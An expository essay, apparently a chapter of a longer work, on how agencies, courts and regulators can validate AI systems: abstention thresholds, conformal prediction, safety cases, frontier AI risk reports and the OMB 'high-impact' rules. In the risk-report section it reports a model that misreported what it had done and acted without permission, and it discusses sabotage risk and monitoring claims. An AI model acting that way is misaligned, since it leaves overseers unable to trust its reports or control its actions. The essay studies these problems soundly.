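Some systems can abstain, which means that they answer only when their confidence is above a threshold and leave other cases to a person. The right threshold depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, and suppose a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as having a person decide. Using the answer is then worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*k* < 1, or

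*p* > 1 − 1/*k*.

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent. The confidence figures must also be calibrated, so that about 90 per cent of answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right.

Language models often answer when they should abstain. Demir replaced the right holding in 1,670 of CaseHOLD's 5,314 test questions so that no option was correct, and the six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of them. Most of these models were cheap and all ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30 per cent of the altered questions, but it also abstained on 26 per cent of the questions that had a right answer. The text-generating models each abstained on at most 8 per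 cent of those.

Compared with the most cautious text-generating model, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks on the altered questions but abstained unnecessarily on at least 650 more of the others. That is worthwhile if a wrong citation is worse than about five extra look-ups, which seems likely for a court filing.

### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way of setting the threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let *X* be a new case, *Y* its right answer, and *C*(*X*) the set of answers that the method keeps for that case. Then

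P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the user is willing to accept. With α = 0.2, the set contains the right answer at least 80 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds for any underlying system, but a poor one will often leave several answers in the set.

Suppose a benefits agency has software that gives a probability to each of three answers: pay in full, pay in part, or refuse. The agency takes nine closed claims that the developer did not use in training, establishes the right answers, and notes the probability that the software gave to each right answer. From highest to lowest, these are

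0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77, 0.68, 0.52, 0.35, 0.12.

With *n* calibration cases, the threshold is the value in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.35. For each new claim, the agency keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.35. If the software gives 0.85 to full payment, 0.10 to part payment and 0.05 to refusal, only full payment remains and the agency can use that answer. If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12, two answers remain and an officer decides the claim.

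The guarantee comes from ranking all ten claims by the probability assigned to their right answers. If the new claim comes from the same source as the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten.

The 80 per cent figure is an average, not a guarantee for each claim. If 90 per cent of claims are simple and 10 per cent are complicated, the set could contain the right answer for 86 per cent of the simple claims and only 26 per cent of the complicated ones, and the average would still be 80. The figure is also an average over all the samples of nine calibration claims that the agency might have drawn. With only nine, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the threshold will cover less than 65 per cent of future claims. With 999, coverage would nearly always be between 77 and 83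 per cent.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among claims for which the software gives a single answer. Suppose the software gives one answer for 60 claims in 100 and two answers for the other 40, and the pairs always include the right one. All 20 permitted misses could fall among the 60 claims with a single answer, so the agency would decide a third of those wrongly. The agency should measure that error rate separately.

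The ranking argument fails when new claims differ from the calibration claims. This could happen if the agency changes its form, Parliament changes the law or a recession brings in different claimants. In court, a party could also run the software on many versions of a question and offer only the favourable answer, so the case would no longer be random. Choosing the threshold also requires cases with known answers, so abstention still depends on some validation even though it sorts individual outputs.

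### Forecasts, judgements and advice

Nobody can do an output check on a forecast before making the decision that depends on it. If software gives a defendant a 20 per cent chance of missing his court date, even whether he turns up will not show that the figure was right or wrong. Researchers can only validate the software by comparing many such forecasts with what happened. For some advice, the outcome needed to judge it is never known. A social worker who follows a recommendation to leave a child with his parents will not find out how the child would have done in foster care.

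When an output cannot be verified, people often use expert opinion as the standard, but experts may not agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Estimated agreement was only 53 per cent before the researchers discussed their scores. It rose to 68 per cent after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues counted only preferences held with strong confidence. It reached 77 per cent when they also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

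The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Most of the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

These results are a good reason not to let any of these models choose between such proposals alone. They don't show that the experts were right, because finding out would mean carrying out both projects in each pair. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong estimated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The filtering also removed the comparisons the experts were least sure about, which an official making real decisions can't do.

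Models do much better at research when someone can score the result. Anthropic reports that AI agents developed methods for reducing ten measurable failures in language models, and that the best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Anyone could test the agents' methods without trusting the agents' judgement.

Other researchers have tried to assess research proposals using later evidence or a larger set of judgments. *TastyBench* uses citation counts, which take years to accumulate and reflect attention as well as quality. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reviewers' scores for 1,099 machine-learning proposals, which are again expert opinions.

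People can still catch some bad advice by checking its facts, sums and citations. But a proposal with perfect citations and a correct budget can waste two years. Under default exclusion, an official could treat such a proposal as a suggestion to investigate but couldn't rely on the AI's recommendation. The exception is when neither a test nor an output check is possible and the gatekeeper accepts a reasoned argument instead.

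## Setting out the evidence in a safety case

Often no single error rate can settle whether to use an AI system. The gatekeeper may have a test on old cases, a plan for staff to review the results and some experience from another agency, each of which covers part of the question. A safety case sets out how such evidence supports a conclusion. North Sea oil operators, for example, have to submit one before they start operating. Critics can see which steps the conclusion depends on and challenge them, although a safety case doesn't make weak evidence stronger.

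### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim, which the gatekeeper has to accept or reject. This claim is usually too broad to test directly, so the proponent divides it into narrower claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing those until each one rests on evidence, such as test results or maintenance records.

An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or narrower claims to a broader one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) states that an argument can start from assumptions as well as known facts. An assumption is something the argument needs but nobody has backed with evidence.

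A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. Suppose a factory claims that its smoke alarm works because it sounded in a test last month. A worker's report that smoke failed to set off the alarm yesterday would rebut the claim. Learning that the tester only pressed a button would undercut it, because the alarm may work but the test did not show that it detects smoke.

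### A fragment for one use of a language model

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 disability claims a month, about 50 of them from people who are dying. Clerks now read every claim on arrival and pass 90 per cent of these urgent ones to a fast-track team, while the rest wait for months. The agency wants a language model to flag urgent claims instead, with officers skimming the claims it doesn't flag. The table shows part of the agency's safety case. (All the figures are invented.)

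| | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | At least 95 per cent of dying claimants get a decision within two weeks | The three claims below | Nothing else delays these claims |
| 1 | The model flags at least 92 per cent of urgent claims on arrival | It missed 20 of 400 past urgent claims | New claims resemble those 400, and the supplier does not change the model |
| 2 | Officers find at least half of the others within a week | They found 40 of 60 urgent claims that the agency slipped into the queue | Claims the model misses are no harder for people to spot |
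| 3 | The fast-track team decides each urgent claim within a week | Its records for the past two years | The team can keep up |

The model missed 5 per cent of the test claims, so the upper bound on its true miss rate is about 7.2 per cent. If it misses at most 8 per cent and officers find half of those, the model and officers together miss no more than 4 per cent of dying claimants, which would satisfy the safety case's top claim.

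An officer objects that people and the model probably miss the same claims, such as one where the claimant writes only that she has "stopped treatment". The officers' trial used a mixture of 60 easy and hard claims, so it is poor evidence of how well officers catch the ones the model misses. This weakens the case for the 4 per cent figure, which was derived from the two tests. The agency responds by hiding the model's 20 misses among ordinary claims, and officers find only 7 of them. This means 13 of the 400 claims got past both, with an upper bound of 5.1 per cent, so the agency concedes that it hasn't shown 95 per cent and lowers the top claim to 94. Lowering a target after a disappointing test is usually a bad sign, but the minimum the gatekeeper needs here is still the clerks' 90 per cent.

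The manager of the fast-track team then points out that the model also flags 4 per cent of the claims that aren't urgent. Her team would receive 398 false alarms a month as well as about 47 urgent claims, but it can decide only 250 claims a month. The third claim in the safety case would therefore be false, however good the model was at finding dying claimants. The agency can fix this by moving enough officers to the team for it to decide 500 claims a month.

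The last defeater is harder to deal with. The officers knew that the agency was testing them, and in normal work only about one unflagged claim in 4,000 will be urgent. After a year of finding almost nothing they may stop reading carefully, and no test before launch can rule that out. The agency concedes this, but calculates that even if the officers found nothing at all, the model alone would still flag about 93 per cent of urgent claims at the pessimistic end of its test result, compared with 90 per cent for the clerks. A gatekeeper who trusts the clerks' figure can reasonably accept this doubt, and should require the agency to keep slipping known urgent claims into the queue.

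### Where the practice comes from and how much proof is enough

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, while *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the 1950s. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard gave safety cases an explicit structure of claims and arguments, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on everyday reasoning. Standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste now recommend them.

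In Britain the standard of proof often combines a fixed limit with the duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, generally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above one in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. It usually asks for nothing more when the risk is below about one in a million. The duty, with its test of gross disproportion, applies to risks between the upper limit and that lower level.

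Suppose a valve would cost £200,000 and prevent an expected 0.05 deaths over the life of a platform. If officials value preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £100,000. The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a cost of twice the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the operator should fit it. The regulator has not set the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so this judgment could be disputed.

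Applied to AI, this test would be stricter than a limit on error rates. The benefits agency's system could make far fewer errors than its clerks and still fail if the agency refused to spend a few hours a month checking it with planted claims. But the test only covers which safeguards to add, so a gatekeeper also has to consider the harm of delaying a system that would already be an improvement.

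### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

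The Nimrod safety case failed mainly because people working on it widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, according to the inquiry quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The safety record was real evidence, but weaker than they thought. Engineers had added air-to-air refuelling only in the 1980s, so part of the record came from flights without that hazard. The case could fail without anyone falsifying anything because its writers treated the top claim as settled and saw their job as documenting it.

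In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety", with long documents in obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. He had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name would not stop anyone from assuming that a system is safe, but it describes the job as finding risks.

### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

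Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made a more general version of this criticism, including in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to fall into confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and giving too little weight to signs that it isn't. Leveson wants engineers to focus on finding ways the system could cause harm. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

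Appointing an independent reviewer is not enough to correct the bias, since the Nimrod case had an independent adviser. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 approach, add that outside reviewers are usually involved only occasionally and near the end. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020) they propose that the developers themselves search for defeaters throughout the work and record how they dealt with each one. They also describe a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. If the benefits agency had asked someone to argue that dying claimants would wait longer with the model, that person would probably have soon found the overloaded fast-track team.

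Another reply is to state how confident the proponent is. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one method, which is to report the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. The benefits agency would report two out of three if lowering the top claim counts as resolving one. But this method counts every defeater equally, so the agency could raise ten trivial ones, answer them all and report twelve out of thirteen without making the scheme any safer. More elaborate methods calculate a probability for the top claim, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results in practice. It is more useful to list each remaining doubt and estimate the harm if it is justified.

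These replies reduce the bias but depend on people who want to find problems. Default exclusion gives the proponent a reason to look for defeaters only if the gatekeeper rejects cases that omit obvious ones. If gatekeepers accept any case that is long and well organised, default exclusion rewards good writing rather than the search for defeaters.

It is also unclear whether safety cases make systems safer. In 2020, Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, found almost no research on the question. The main review relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Some critics think the money spent on safety cases would do more good if regulators wrote detailed technical standards and companies followed them. Running the same large project twice to compare results would cost too much,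 but researchers could plant known hazards in a small design and see whether teams writing a safety case found more of them than teams using a checklist. Until there is such evidence, a gatekeeper should not accept a safety case in place of a direct test that the proponent could afford to run.

### Risk reports on frontier AI

In 2024 researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer might make about catastrophic harm: the model is unable to cause it, safeguards would prevent it, the model would behave well even if it could cause it, or trustworthy AI advisers judge the model safe. Goemans and colleagues published a safety case template covering the risk of cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined one claim in that template, that monitoring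 would detect every novel attack within a day. Goemans and colleagues had recorded a defeater, or reason for doubt, against the evidence for this claim, but had not explained whether they would fix the problem or accept the doubt.

Arguments from inability are the easiest to test but stop working as models improve. Anthropic had used tests to show that its models could not automate research, but by August 2026 the models were scoring too well on the best of these tests for the results to show this, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary.

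Some company policies and laws now require something close to a safety case. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI agree to justify why a model's most serious risks are acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail, which is in effect a list of possible defeaters. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not the full argument.

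Anthropic has published several long arguments of this kind. In its 2025 pilot report, it concluded that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic described the pilot report as practice for obligations it may later have under its own safety policy.

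Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Both kinds of evidence came after the model's release, so a gatekeeper would not have had them when deciding whether to allow it. Under default exclusion, the gatekeeper should have rejected the case until Anthropic repaired it, even though its conclusion was probably right.

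The 186-page August report was less reassuring. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of its safety classifiers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, credits the company with disclosing alarming information that it didn't have to reveal. That is a good sign, because a team that assumes its product is safe seldom looks for such problems.

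Anthropic was less open about how much AI was speeding up its own research. This matters because faster research could produce new models sooner than anyone can make them safe. In the public version, the company said that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

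METR also estimated about two for October, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. With so much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means nothing. The more serious fault is that Anthropic had written down a defeater to its own claim and left it out of the version most people would read. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

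According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of METR's work. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, and the redactions may even serve safety, but the public still has to trust the reviewer instead of examining the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under tighter terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

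OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

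The decision is decent evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests were more than a formality, since the company gave up a product it had planned to launch within weeks. But OpenAI both set the standard and ran the tests, and comparing a model with its predecessor cannot show that the predecessor was safe enough.

### Releasing a model and relying on its output

A case for releasing a model has a different top claim from a case for relying on its output in a particular decision. Anthropic's reports are about catastrophes, but a model could pose almost no risk of one and still miss a third of the dying claimants at the benefits agency. Conversely, OpenAI was right to worry about releasing GPT-6.1 Astra as an agent, but the model might have sorted claims very well on a computer where it had no tools to misuse.

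A safety case changes with the decision it supports, even for one system in one company. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example in which a company called RobotCorp is deciding whether to fund more work on a coding agent. The conclusion of the safety case is therefore only that a case for deployment could be made once RobotCorp has added certain controls and gathered the evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy. A manager who read only the conclusion could easily mistake it for permission to deploy.

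An agency or court that wants to rely on an output therefore needs its own safety case, though evidence from the developer's case can be useful. OpenAI's finding about deception would matter a great deal if the benefits agency's only evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra had read every page of a claim was the model's own report. It would matter much less if the agency had tested the model by comparing its flags with the right answers, provided the model behaved the same way in normal work as in the test.

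## Choosing who decides and when exceptions are allowed

After a benefits agency writes a safety case, someone must accept or reject it. The manager who bought the software has a strong incentive to accept it, while an outsider may be impartial but unable to follow the evidence. In the United States, judges, the FDA and federal agencies reviewing their own systems have all done this job, and their records differ widely.

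### Judges

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a random sample of 400 state judges about the *Daubert* factors, which include whether anyone has tested a method and how often it is wrong. Most of the judges called the factors useful. But when asked how they would apply them, only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, which means that a test could prove the claim wrong, and about as few understood error rates. The judges did far better on peer review and general acceptance, which they can look into without statistics.

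The judges answered by telephone, without the briefs and experts they would have in a real case, so the survey probably understates what they can do in court. But experiments with written material are not much more encouraging. In 2000 the psychologists Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave Florida judges a description of a study an expert wanted to present. Some versions had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group, and the judges were about as willing to admit those as the sound version. Jacqueline Chorn and Kovera reported in 2019 that judges' decisions also did not depend on the reliability or validity of a psychological test.

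*Daubert* seems to have made federal judges stricter in civil cases. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, a survey of judicial practice, describes Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill's study of reported opinions. The likelihood of a dispute over reliability rose from 68–71 per cent in the four years before *Daubert* to 76–89 per cent in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find the expert unreliable. Raloff reported in *Science News* that 75 per cent of judges in a 1991 Federal Judicial Center survey had accepted all the expert evidence offered to them. When the Center repeated the question in 1998, the figure was 59 per cent.

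Other studies found little or no effect. In 2002, Jennifer Groscup and colleagues examined nearly 700 criminal appeals and found that courts admitted experts about as often after *Daubert* as before. In 2005, Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon reasoned that if *Daubert* were much stricter than *Frye*, defendants sued in *Frye* states would be more eager to move their cases to federal court, but they found no sign of this.

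Stricter judges are not necessarily better at telling good methods from bad. Suppose half of the methods that parties offer are sound, and a judge excludes 40 per cent of them without being able to tell which are sound. Half of the methods she excludes will be sound, and the remaining evidence will be no better than what she started with.

Judges have also screened evidence least where people's liberty is at stake. The law professor Michael Risinger found in 2000 that defendants in federal civil cases won about two-thirds of their challenges to the other side's experts, while criminal defendants won fewer than one in ten. In the appeals that Groscup and colleagues studied, trial judges had admitted about 96 per cent of the prosecution's experts and 8 per cent of the defence's. Those appeals exaggerate the difference, because prosecutors can rarely appeal after an acquittal, so cases that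 a defence expert helped to win seldom reach an appeal court, but the direction is the same in both studies. Unlike a company facing a large damages claim, most people accused of a crime can't pay for a good challenge to a bad method. Leaving default exclusion to judges would therefore protect criminal defendants poorly unless the rule also included funding for their experts.

### Access to the software in *State v. Pickett*

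Even a well-funded expert needs something to examine. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, the prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to a suspect. The defence wanted to read the source code before a hearing on the program's reliability. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, offered a supervised inspection, with only handwritten notes allowed and a $1 million penalty if anything leaked. He also said the code had about 170,000 lines and would take a person eight and a half years to read.

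The trial judge refused the defence's request, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2021. It held that a defendant facing evidence from novel software of this kind was entitled to the code and to records of its design, tests, bugs and changes, under an order protecting the company's secrets. The prosecution had cited many validation studies, but people from the company had helped write a lot of them. The court also noted that outsiders had found mistakes in two similar programs. In one, developed by New York City's laboratory, a defence expert discovered an undisclosed step that dropped some data from the calculation.

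A year later, in *Wakefield*, New York's highest court accepted the same program's results although the defendant had never seen the code. New Jersey's approach is better suited to default exclusion, because a judge who doesn't understand the statistics has to rely on an opposing party who understands them. The records of bugs and changes were probably more useful than the code, as they would have been to the Horizon sub-postmasters. A neural network's code reveals even less, and the most useful form of access is letting the defence run the system on test cases it chooses. A protective order can allow that without revealing secrets.

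### The FDA

The FDA has expertise that most judges lack. It employs engineers, statisticians and doctors, can demand data before a device goes on sale, and can press the manufacturer to recall it afterwards. In 2025 its public list of authorised AI devices passed 1,200.

The published evidence for these devices is thinner than that expertise would suggest. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 (43 per cent) and randomised trials for only 22. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* examined the FDA's own summaries for 903 devices and found that 56 per cent reported a clinical performance study, while 24 per cent explicitly stated that there was none. Companies may give the FDA data that they never publish, so the agency may have seen more evidence than is public. But without published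 evidence, a hospital can't judge whether a device suits its patients.

Another 2025 study, in *JAMA Health Forum*, followed 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, in 182 events, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalled devices had often reached the market without clinical validation. The 6 per cent recall rate doesn't measure how often devices make errors, since some recalls fix minor faults and a device whose missed tumours go unnoticed may never be recalled. But a trial before sale has the best chance of catching faults that would appear within a year.

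The main weakness of FDA review is the legal test, not the staff. Most AI devices qualify by being substantially equivalent to an existing device, so the agency's statisticians can't insist on a trial for each one. The FDA does learn about some of its mistakes because manufacturers must report serious malfunctions, whereas a judge who admits a bad program's output as evidence usually hears nothing more about it.

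### Federal agencies and the "principal basis" test

Much of the AI that American officials use is never reviewed by a judge or the FDA. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the White House, makes each agency the gatekeeper for its own AI. OMB's 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, gave agencies a year to bring their "high-impact" AI up to a minimum standard or safely stop using it. This is a form of default exclusion in which the proponent and the gatekeeper work for the same organisation.

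OMB defines AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to services. It presumes that AI meets this definition when used for certain purposes, including medical diagnosis, bail and parole, eligibility for benefits, fraud detection and federal hiring. An official can rebut the presumption by writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who is also supposed to champion the agency's AI goals.

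For high-impact AI, the agency must

- test the system before use;
- write an impact assessment;
- monitor the system once it is running;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- invite feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment is the best part of OMB's requirements. It must compare the system's expected benefit with the agency's existing process, and someone at the agency who had no part in developing the system must review it and comment. A named official must then sign to accept the risk. However, OMB sets no maximum error rate, so an agency can test a system, find that it performs worse than its staff, and still comply if an official accepts the result.

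An agency that can't see a supplier's code or data must find another way to test. OMB suggests either sending queries to the system and observing the answers, or giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. Querying the system is much safer, because a supplier that has the test cases can tune its product to them.

### What happened in April 2026

Agencies' 2025 inventories gave little sign that the agencies were ready. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies, 445 of them high-impact. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

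The deadline was 3 April 2026. FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs filled in the nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including systems that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA's inventory showed that the independent review of its one high-impact use was unfinished, although a spokesperson said the proper safeguards were in place.

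The Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system, and its one remaining high-impact use in operation still didn't meet all the requirements. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security posted no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but it had a year's notice.

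The deadline clearly made some agencies do work they had put off, but it is less clear whether it kept bad systems out. Veterans Affairs withdrew very few of its systems, which could mean that nearly all of them were good or that the review was easy to pass. Completed forms can't show which is true without the test results.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department had retired Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely a person in immigration proceedings was to abscond. This may be the rule's most valuable result, or the department may have retired the score for unrelated reasons. It published no explanation, so officials elsewhere who use similar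 scores can't learn from the decision.

### Relabelling

Some relabelling is correct. An AI office assistant at a laboratory is unlikely to be the basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and a cautious official may have put it in the wrong category at first. Other changes are harder to defend. In the July update, Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities, gave no reason and deleted its earlier text about safeguards. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary and a justification for each such decision, as far as law and policy allow.

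According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies put 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". Many said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Brookings found 32 uses that had a label equivalent to high-impact in 2024 and lost it in 2025, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department. Agencies gave the same reason for more than half of the 32. They kept the label on most of the uses that already had it, 175 in all, and added it to eight others.

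Departments vary widely in how often they label their AI uses "high impact." FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that Health and Human Services gave the label to two of its nearly 450 uses. The share was 23 per cent at Homeland Security, 36 per cent at Justice and 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. One of the unlabelled tools at Health and Human Services extracts details from reports about the safety of children who have left the department's care. In 2024 the department described a very similar tool as also recommending which reports to read first, but the new description omits this. If the tool no longer makes recommendations, leaving it unlabelled may be right, but a missed detail could still delay help for a child.

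The phrase "principal basis" was already in the Biden administration's version of the rule, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued at the time that Homeland Security was reading it narrowly. The phrase suits a system that decides a case alone, but most systems feed into a person's decision, and an official can nearly always say that the person's judgement was the main basis. FedScoop reported that the department used this reasoning for a Palantir tool called ELITE, saying that the tool's outputs were limited to standardised addresses.

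In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Under the office's memo, if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review is the justification for the decision. The office was trying to help agencies it considered overly cautious, and it reminded them that a high-impact label doesn't forbid anything.

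This resembles the FDA's exemption for advice that doctors can review, and it has the same weakness of assuming that the review happens and catches mistakes. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, said in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because his department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents that would do the work and report back, with strict limits on their access, rather than about hiring. But a personnel office that has lost staff faces the same pressure, and its AI could keep the lower label long after anyone had time to review its output.

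Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Officials could answer that more easily, but the test would also cover a search box. A better test would measure the AI's influence. The agency could take 200 old job applications and give each to two groups of officials, one of which sees a high AI score and the other a low one. If officials would interview 60 per cent of the applicants when the score is high and 30 per cent when it is low, the score has a significant effect on the decision, even if the job description calls for human judgement. The experiment would take a few days of staff time, and the agency could reuse the result for similar tools.

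### Independence, expertise, reasons and appeal

No existing gatekeeper has every quality the job needs.

| | Judge | FDA | Agency's chief AI officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | From both parties | From the manufacturer | Works for the agency |
| Expertise | Seldom in statistics | Specialist staff | Varies |
| Access to the system | Whatever the parties obtain | Data the law lets it demand | Own records, though a supplier may withhold code |
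| Published reasons | Often a ruling | A summary | A short summary, sometimes missing |
| Who can appeal | The parties | The manufacturer | Nobody outside the agency, as to the label |

Independence matters most for deciding whether the rule applies, because an agency that wrongly answers "no" never has to produce any other evidence. For example, managers at the Small Business Administration said that a system the agency was piloting to flag possible fraud in pandemic loans was not high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with legal independence, disagreed. The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory. The inspector general recommended a better process for identifying high-impact uses, and the agency agreed. The inspector general didn't need to know much about machine learning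 to see that flagging a loan as fraudulent could hurt the borrower.

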